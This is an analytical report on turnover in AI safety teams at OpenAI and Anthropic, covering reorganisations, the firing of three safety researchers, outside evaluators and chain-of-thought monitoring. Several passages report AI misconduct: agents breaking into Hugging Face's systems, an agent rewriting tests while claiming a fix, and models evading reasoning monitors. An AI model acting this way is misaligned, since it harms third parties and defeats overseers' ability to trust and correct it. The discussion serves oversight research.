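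Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. The press accounts do not give Heidecke's own reasons. Gizmodo offered a generous reading, that the industry is immature and the right place for safety checks keeps moving, and a harsher one, that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to ship faster, though it admitted it had no direct evidence for the latter. An anonymous source told Axios that the summer's departures were a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), but the article was mainly about commercial executives and the remark did not single out Heidecke.

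Sandhini Agarwal also left in July. She became chair of the Safety Advisory Group in early 2025, and a spokesperson said then that she effectively ran all of OpenAI's safety governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Her one-year term should have ended by the time she left, so someone else may already have replaced her as chair. The framework that set out the group's duties did not name its members.

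The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. The entry on the OECD's AI site also recorded this as fact. But on 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" and did not mention an interim role. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

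Both sides say that specialists now lead each subject, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro also stayed, and now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining group still counts as a team. It has no head of its own, and Jain is now responsible for comparing different kinds of risk while also running the rest of Safety Systems.

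OpenAI had tried something similar in the spring of 2025, when it spread preparedness work across several teams. Eight months later it was advertising for a head of preparedness. It has never explained the reversal, which is therefore only weak evidence that the 2025 arrangement had worked badly. Unlike that arrangement, the new one has a publicly named leader.

### Posts that nobody filled

The earliest case was the AGI readiness team led by Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, the company disbanded the team and moved its work to other departments. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, later named his departure and the team's disbanding among her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Her account is better evidence that one departure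 can lead to another than the close timing of departures in most of these cases.

OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, on the day Mira Murati announced she was leaving, and put Achiam in charge. In February 2026, Platformer reported that the company had broken up the team and transferred its seven employees. According to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026), OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

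Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment despite the similar names, although Gizmodo treated it as the successor. Platformer described Mission Alignment's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whereas Superalignment was meant to find out how to control a superhuman model. Breaking up Mission Alignment probably reduced OpenAI's ability to detect an unsafe system only slightly. It may have weakened the last step of oversight, getting a finding acted on, more than that, because fewer people were left whose job was to ask whether a decision fitted the mission. Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and resigned about five months later, after the team had closed.

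Bakalar's exit in August 2026 is the clearest case of a truck factor of one. The Financial Times reported that Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year, and Tom's Guide added that she was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. If that report is right, no colleague could have known her job the way Jain already knew much of Heidecke's when he left.

It is unclear how much of her work stopped when she left. The word "dedicated" does not rule out colleagues who deal with ethical questions as part of other jobs, as Vallone's team did. Those colleagues may have picked up her work, but an ethical objection from someone whose main job is to improve the product may carry less weight or never be raised. The reports gave no reason for her departure. Tom's Guide warned that without evidence it would be unfair to assume that OpenAI's safety staff were all leaving over one shared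 disagreement.

### The author of the safety reports

David Robinson worked at OpenAI through every change in the table. His title was Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and of the system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes his resignation essay, he was the lead writer of the card for Astra, the flagship model of September 2026. After three and a half years, he considered himself one of the company's longest-serving employees.

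He explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and argued that the newest models are too dangerous for trial and error. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety experts from other fields, and said that as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and wanted it in place before companies build much more capable systems.

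According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". An employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment "a massive success" in an exchange with Brundage, who regretted helping to spread the term. Achiam, by then a former colleague, thought the core of Robinson's critique was correct, and remembered him as sober and without preformed opinions about existential risk. The essay deserves more weight because Robinson knew the safety reports at first hand and wasn't a long-standing pessimist, but his diagnosis of the company's culture is still one man's view. He said he ought to have stayed to change it but found that next to impossible at the pace OpenAI was moving.

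Robinson's successor inherits the 12 reports and the framework, which record what OpenAI decided to publish. They are less likely to include claims he cut because the evidence was too thin, or to show which test results needed rechecking before anyone relied on them.

Some of the missing knowledge is about who is doing what. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Whoever writes a safety report has to find these things out. Robinson presumably knew whom to ask after 12 reports, but a newcomer will have to learn that as a launch date approaches.

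Deciding whether a launch needs a safety report takes judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Yet OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model. A successor needs a view on such cases and enough standing to hold to it when a product team disagrees.

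Interpreting the framework poses a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...*, reported that outside experts argued the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary halt. Robinson led the drafting of the framework, so he could explain what a disputed passage was meant to cover. People who join later have only the wording, unless someone kept notes of the arguments behind it.

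Press reports of Robinson's resignation did not name a successor. He said that he "led" and "oversaw" the writing, so he had co-authors, and one of them is the most likely successor. A co-author would already have much of the know-how but would not automatically have Robinson's authority with other teams, and with a launch every three and a half months, would not have long to build it.

### Should safety report to research?

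Chen justified the merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model at the end of development can find problems, but by then its colleagues have made many of the choices that caused them. The Next Web added that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason.

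The main evidence in favour of the merged organisation came in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Astra reaching its highest level of concern for cyberattacks. It slowed the model's development, moved some testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on access. So the merged organisation, or somebody in it, could still hold back a model. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and people who learned their jobs under the old structure may have done most of the work behind it.

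The argument for a separate reporting line is that someone must be able to say no without also being responsible for the next model. Under the new structure, when a researcher wants to launch and a safety lead wants to wait, the disagreement goes to Glaese, who is responsible for both of them. The Next Web also pointed out that when a named team owned the decision on catastrophic risk, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff knew whom to hold accountable.

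The record of separate teams at OpenAI is mixed, though. Superalignment had its own leaders but did not get the compute it was publicly promised. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power, and OpenAI reassigned him anyway. Having a specialist Preparedness team did not prevent the models from attacking Hugging Face. A separate team's independence seems to be worth little unless its leader has standing in the company, and a median tenure of nine months leaves little time to gain it.

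Sharing responsibility for safety also has a poor record, from the spring of 2025. Within weeks of Candela's move, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The company said its practices were still rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. The timing fits the worry that shared responsibility weakens resistance to launch pressure. But competition with other laboratories could have had the same effect however OpenAI organized its safety work, and the cuts may have begun while Candela was still in charge.

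OpenAI does have separate safety oversight at board level through Kolter's committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a four-person panel. The committee relies on staff to bring it problems, so staff turnover affects it too. OpenAI named five staff members to the original committee in May 2024, and by April 2025 only two of them, Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight, still held the same or similar roles. In September 2026 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board, and said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". His technical judgment should make him less dependent on staff to tell him which questions to ask.

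Since Robinson left, OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access to check its safety work from within. This gives OpenAI critics whose careers do not depend on Glaese or Jain. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

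The assessors' access is narrower than the "employee-level" access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Apollo's team will have six people and stay for four months, long enough to cover about one major launch at OpenAI's average pace.

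## What depended on the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026?

Around the start of October 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors, it fired three safety researchers whose work took them outside the company. Tomek Korbak dealt with METR, the non-profit evaluator that had investigated OpenAI that summer. Mikita Balesni worked with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang backed a public call to slow AI development. None of them held the senior posts that OpenAI kept having to refill, but each had contacts that were personal and not attached to the job.

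### Reading a model's reasoning

Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on chain-of-thought monitoring. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer or act. An agent may report that it has fixed a program, for example, while its written reasoning shows that it rewrote the tests instead. Much of what investigators learned about the July break-in at Hugging Face came from the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

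The method works only while models need the scratchpad. A conventional language model passes information through its processing layers once to produce each token (a word or part of one). Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more computation before producing each token. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a scratchpad were 8.6 times those of the next best model. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. It also wrote that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

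Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the computational depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The critics, including the three researchers, were more worried about later models that might loop much more.

### Three jobs that reached outside the company

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI allowed METR a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs.

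Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators, two METR employees and Greenblatt, first got two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. With so little time and so much material, an insider who knows which logs matter and what a strange entry means can save outsiders days of work.

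Korbak also advocated for outside groups within OpenAI. He said he had raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, OpenAI told the Journal. Both concerns are reasonable, and the contact person has to balance them every day.

Balesni's work depended even more on other companies. In 2025, before either man joined OpenAI, he and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that a model's chain of thought offers a "rare glimpse" into how AI agents make decisions, and that developers should preserve it. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper gave senior people at these four competitors a shared position on a design question, though it did not bind the companies.

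In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this shift, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing the scratchpad. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

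Balesni could not have done this work from inside one company. If opaque models turn out to be more capable, a developer that keeps its models readable will fall behind rivals that don't, so each developer needs some assurance that the others will keep theirs readable too. Balesni said the work required talking to third parties daily.

Wang's role is harder to establish. She signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the summer's open letter from employees of AI companies, which asked for a slower pace so that safety research could keep up. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it appeared with 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Wang later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading laboratories. After the firings, thezvi quoted a commentator who called the three researchers central to the letter,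 the METR investigation and the push for a shared monitorability standard. Wang's own post and the Journal's report describe her only as a signatory.

### From a leaked story to the firings

METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident in late August. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too warned against an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. On 9 September US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and made Astra less auditable.

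Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff the company was investigating the leak. In the second half of September, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

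A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October. OpenAI wrote on Friday 9 October that they had happened the previous week, so they probably took place between 28 September and 2 October.

The three then wrote to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The three published the letter the next day, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

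### Two accounts of the firings

OpenAI gave its position mainly in the 9 October note, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, and in a spokeswoman's answers to the Journal. The three researchers gave their own in posts, interviews and the letter.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | They believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy |
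| Explanation given to them | The company generally keeps employment matters private | OpenAI gave them nothing in writing about what information they had mishandled |
| Contact with outside groups | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak: talking to METR was his job. Balesni: OpenAI said he spoke too much to safety groups and implied that he had leaked secrets, which he denies |
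| Wang's opening of an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI gave her this as the only reason. She had the access for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |
| Retaliation | It has never fired anyone for raising concerns | The firings warn others against raising concerns or working closely with outside groups |

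OpenAI and the researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to Greenblatt, partly on Signal, and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They disagree about whether this broke the rules at the time and whether it was the real reason for the firings. According to Financial Express, the researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation in real time. If so, two people could honestly disagree about what the rules allowed.

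OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled or who received it. It may have good legal reasons, but outsiders cannot test a finding they have not seen. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Their denials are also hard to test, because deleted messages cannot show whether a conversation was harmless or a leak.

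It is also unclear why OpenAI fired Wang. She says the company told her it was for accessing the email, but OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. OpenAI may have objected to something she did afterwards, though she says she shared the contents with nobody. The investigation's written findings would probably settle the question, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could ask for them.

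### How one investigation removed two contacts

The three lost their jobs on the same afternoon, in a joint but involuntary departure. Shared contacts may have contributed more to the firings than shared convictions. Korbak and Balesni both talked to Greenblatt, and the security team was looking for leaks to him. A manager worried about depending on Korbak could sensibly have asked Balesni to be the second contact with METR. That would have helped if Korbak had left for a better-paid job, but in September the same investigation would have removed both.

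An employee who acts as a company's contact with an outside evaluator needs the evaluator to believe what they say and the company to believe they will keep its secrets. Korbak and Balesni had earned some trust from evaluators before they joined OpenAI, by leading a paper with people from several companies. They kept that trust when they left, because OpenAI could withdraw only its own.

The two accounts differ on when the loss happened. If OpenAI is right, the relationship had already failed when the researchers mishandled information, and the firings only made that official. If the researchers are right, the firings ended a working channel between the company and its outside critics. Either way, OpenAI needed a new person for the job.

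There was no time for a handover. Korbak said a security guard took his badge after the meeting and walked him out. A successor can still read the messages he exchanged with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack, but not any that disappeared from Signal. This supports OpenAI's preference for approved channels, because a company cannot pass on a conversation it has no record of. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right about the security, but the practice makes it harder for anyone else to take over.

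### What a successor would have to rebuild

OpenAI kept most of the technical skill. It had published *Monitoring Monitorability* and released its tests for how readable a model's reasoning is, so a new researcher would not have to start from nothing. Pachocki, who has far more standing than any of the three had, has argued publicly that monitorability matters, though he is also responsible for the research that produces more capable models. OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers also predate the dispute, and it described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), almost a year before the firings.

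Trust between people is slower to replace. Suppose OpenAI removes a paragraph from an evaluator's report, and OpenAI's contact says the paragraph described a trade secret and had no bearing on safety. The evaluator may accept this from someone they have worked with for months, but would give a newcomer's word less weight. The example is close to real practice. After a pilot in which METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's safety systems, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

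Balesni's successor would have a harder job than Korbak's successor, because the subject is so close to what companies most want to hide. Whether a model's reasoning stays readable depends partly on its architecture, or internal design. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026 but told its own employees not to discuss model architectures with them. Balesni's successor would therefore have to negotiate over the effects of a design without describing it. Balesni had a reputation from the 2025 paper and, by the researchers' account, the support of OpenAI executives and board members. His counterparts at other companies may now be more careful about what they send his successor, because they know OpenAI asked to see private messages.

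Much less of Wang's contribution depended on her staying. The open letter still has its signatures and endorsements. If she was also the person who persuaded colleagues to sign, as her admirers suggest, a successor would have to earn their confidence.

### Are the remaining staff afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In the letter, the three wrote that employees no longer knew which activities were permitted. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

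This evidence is thin because it comes second-hand from people in dispute with the company. They did not name the colleagues, who would have had obvious reasons to stay anonymous. Two former employees also criticised the firings, and one of them, Girish Sastry, said OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade. But neither could give a first-hand account of working there in October.

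thezvi noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the firings. Frightened people would keep quiet, but so would people who had followed legal advice or who thought the company was right. David Robinson's public criticism of OpenAI's culture that month doesn't help either, because he resigned before he published it.

A better argument is that the firings would make people cautious whatever their true cause. Understanding AI pointed out that a company that had retaliated against its staff would have strong reasons to deny it. Employees can therefore learn little from a denial, even a true one. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but not exactly which act got them fired. The cautious response is to avoid anything similar, including conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

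OpenAI replied that safety debates happen there every day and that it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The clear rules that the three asked for would do more, because an employee could check a planned conversation against them. Apollo Research, one of the November assessors, agreed to some rules of this kind with OpenAI. According to the US broadcaster NPR, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it. These rules make it clearer which conversations are allowed, but they also mean that a worried employee cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without the company knowing.

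OpenAI could fairly easily provide better evidence by publishing how many employees asked to speak to assessors and how many requests it refused, or by letting an assessor run an anonymous survey.

### The METR contact and the commitment by December

Korbak said in October that he feared OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship. Under the November agreement, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring had not yet been agreed.

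Lama Ahmad, the frontier assurances lead, has spoken publicly for the assessor programme, but it is unclear whether she or someone else took over Korbak's technical work with METR. This matters because someone can run the contracts well without knowing the logs.

Arguments over access continued in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was interpreting the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

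Losing Korbak probably did not cause this disagreement, though an insider whom both sides trusted might have settled it privately. OpenAI and METR had a similar disagreement in the summer, when Korbak was in the job, and he did not get METR all the access he wanted. A good contact can help an evaluator use the access it has, but people above the contact decide how much to grant.

Balesni saw some of those negotiations in his last week at OpenAI. According to thezvi, he asked colleagues why the company was bargaining over small improvements when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. In November all three former researchers criticised the new agreements as a retreat from that promise, and Korbak called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise". They could criticise the agreements more freely than current employees, but they could no longer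 raise the issue in internal meetings. Coverage of the agreements identified them only as former OpenAI researchers, and it is unclear where they work now.

OpenAI has agreed with the researchers on the principle behind Balesni's proposal, writing in its October note that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The researchers had gone beyond this in their letter, asking OpenAI and other leading developers to stop making changes that further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. OpenAI set no date for a commitment in its note, no minimum level of readability and no condition under which it would hold back a model. Someone still has to negotiate those terms with rival companies, as Balesni had been doing.

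## Why do people leave AI safety teams?

OpenAI fired three researchers, but most other people who leave safety work either resign or lose their place because an employer changes its plans. The cause affects how much of their work the employer can save, because a manager who learns of a departure months ahead can arrange a handover, unlike one who learns of it on social media.

The public attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to how much oversight capacity is lost. Fortune (2026) compared three resignation posts by safety-minded researchers. Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly one million in 48 hours. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on a safety team, so his departure probably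 reduced oversight capacity the least of the three.

Departures that happen close together can also have unrelated causes. CNN (2026) reported that in the week Sharma left, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, and two co-founders quit xAI within 24 hours, during what Elon Musk called a reorganisation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, over an accusation of discrimination that she called false. Nothing in those accounts suggests that one of these exits led to another.

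Nobody has collected exit data across the field, so the judgments in this table are based on a few cases and on the incentives of each type of person who leaves.

| Cause | Warning | One person or several | Chance of a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the employer | Often months, if managers ask | Several, when one decision offends many | Fair, if relations are still good |
| Exhaustion | Visible to close colleagues, easy to miss | One at first, then perhaps whoever takes over the work | Poor |
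| A better offer | Little before the person accepts | One, or several if a former manager recruits them | Fair, but worse if the new employer is a rival |
| Poor fit after hiring | Weeks | One, or a whole team hired together | Little to hand over |
| Closing or redirection | Years for a slow closure, days for a political removal | Up to the entire staff | Good in a slow closure, otherwise poor |

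### Disagreement with the employer

Disagreements tend to build up slowly. Kahn reported that Daniel Kokotajlo told Vox he "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leadership. Leike had argued with his superiors for some time before he resigned. A manager who talks regularly with people in this position should see their departure coming.

Managers can't tell who will leave just from what people believe. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger and Sam Marks, who lead safety work at Anthropic, publicly shared his concern but stayed in their jobs.

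Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at the two companies and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that later in the race, a company under pressure might "skip steps in the oversight process".

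His resignation is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic behaved in the summer of 2026, but better evidence that people inside the company take the danger seriously. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report ETV Bharat published as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

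The departures of Leike and Coxon look much alike to an employer but affect the field very differently. Leike objected to one company, so another could hire him and the field kept his skills. Coxon objected to the AI race itself and left the industry, so no competing lab could have kept him in it.

Sharma's reasons for leaving are harder to classify. He joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and led its safeguards research team from its launch in 2025. In his letter to colleagues, printed in full in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), Sharma wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which sounds like disagreement. But he added that he had seen the same failing in himself and in society, and he praised the company's willingness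 to make difficult decisions. He wrote that he had "achieved what I wanted to here" and hoped to study poetry and do more coaching and community work.

The full letter is closer to an account of a man changing careers, with some vague criticism of his employer, than to a warning about AI, which is how the press mainly treated it. Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he had not been head of safety or in charge of the company's broader safeguards.

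Sharma seems to have left his work in fairly good order. He listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that were already in production and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). His final project, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, came out the week before his last day. It is unclear whether Anthropic had chosen a successor by then, or how long any successor worked alongside him.

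### What leavers could not say

Departures can be sorted by cause only if the people leaving are free to explain why, and for years many at OpenAI were not. Kahn reported that before May 2024, the company had departing employees sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. If they criticised OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, the company could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Employees understood that they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

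Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later said the shares he was prepared to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people can afford that, so criticism from former employees in those years came mostly from people who were unusually committed or wealthy.

After Vox revealed the terms, Altman posted that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would change its paperwork, including for past employees who asked. Vox then published 2023 company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but his account is hard to reconcile with them. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the provision.

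Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing the terms, and that people who had signed them were free to say they had.

These clauses bias the historical record by keeping criticism out of it. People who left OpenAI politely before May 2024 may have been content or may have signed one, and those who left silently could have had any reason. Some of Kahn's sources on the computing power that the Superalignment team did not receive insisted on anonymity because they feared for their vested equity. The clauses also weaken succession, because anyone considering a safety post will want to ask the last holder why they left, and a holder bound by such a clause could not safely answer,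 at least if the answer might become public.

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as sharply. He may be wrong, but a financial motive for his criticism is hard to find.

### Exhaustion

The World Health Organization describes burnout as depleted energy, growing detachment from one's job and a falling sense of effectiveness, resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been managed successfully. The best evidence from a field close to AI safety is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development.

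A study of people working on AI ethics in companies found three obstacles to their work. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethical concerns came second. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on and their knowledge of who does what. Because their companies gave them little formal backing, raising an issue became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

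The finding on reorganisations is directly relevant to OpenAI, which has moved its safety staff several times since 2024. Employees without formal authority get things done through colleagues who trust them, so after each reorganisation they have to win over new colleagues while doing the same job. This could plausibly wear people out, and they could lose influence without leaving the company.

But the study was not designed to measure burnout. Its 25 interviews can show how the pressure works, not how common it is or how many people resigned because of it. The participants also worked on ethics in products, whereas a researcher who tests models for deception has more technical standing in an AI company and may believe that a mistake could kill far more people.

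Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, face a different strain. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argued that red-teamers can suffer psychological harm because they have to act as malicious users, sometimes for hours. They argued by analogy with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and recommended similar protections for red-teamers. They did not survey red-teamers to find out how many suffer this harm.

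As of 2026, no published survey appears to have measured burnout among AI safety staff. In a 2025 survey of the wider software industry by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, about a fifth of respondents were rated as having a critical level of burnout. The survey did not single out safety teams, and people who feel worn out may be more likely to respond. Finding out whether safety work is unusually exhausting would require asking safety staff and other engineers at the same companies the same standard questions.

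Until then, individual cases are a weak substitute. Sharma did not mention burnout in his letter, and his wish to write poetry is not evidence of it. People seldom mention exhaustion publicly when they resign, partly because future employers will read it. Exhaustion is therefore probably behind some exits that people explain in other ways, such as wanting a rest or a new challenge.

Burnout may be the most dangerous cause for a small team. Tired experts tend to drop optional work first, which usually includes writing documentation and training a colleague. When they resign, a handover that might have taken six months of spare afternoons has to fit into two weeks.

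### Better offers and who stays

Hawley noted that two more Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, left to "start something new" around the time Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. These moves drew less comment than the resignations over safety, but new opportunities like these are probably the most common reason people leave.

An employer usually gets little warning, because people negotiate with competitors in private. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, noncompete clauses are largely unenforceable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to such clauses for up to a year, on full pay. The delay keeps recent secrets from competitors, but it doesn't help with a handover if the company also keeps the person away from work.

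Equity vesting dates are more useful to a manager planning for departures. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic staff have to stay for six months before any shares vest. A person who leaves out of conviction may ignore that date, as he did, but somebody who wants a better-paid job has good reason to wait for it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Once employees can sell their own shares, many will be able to afford to leave at the same time. That would be a shared cause of departure that doesn't involve disagreement, and a company could plan for it because the company sets much of the timetable.

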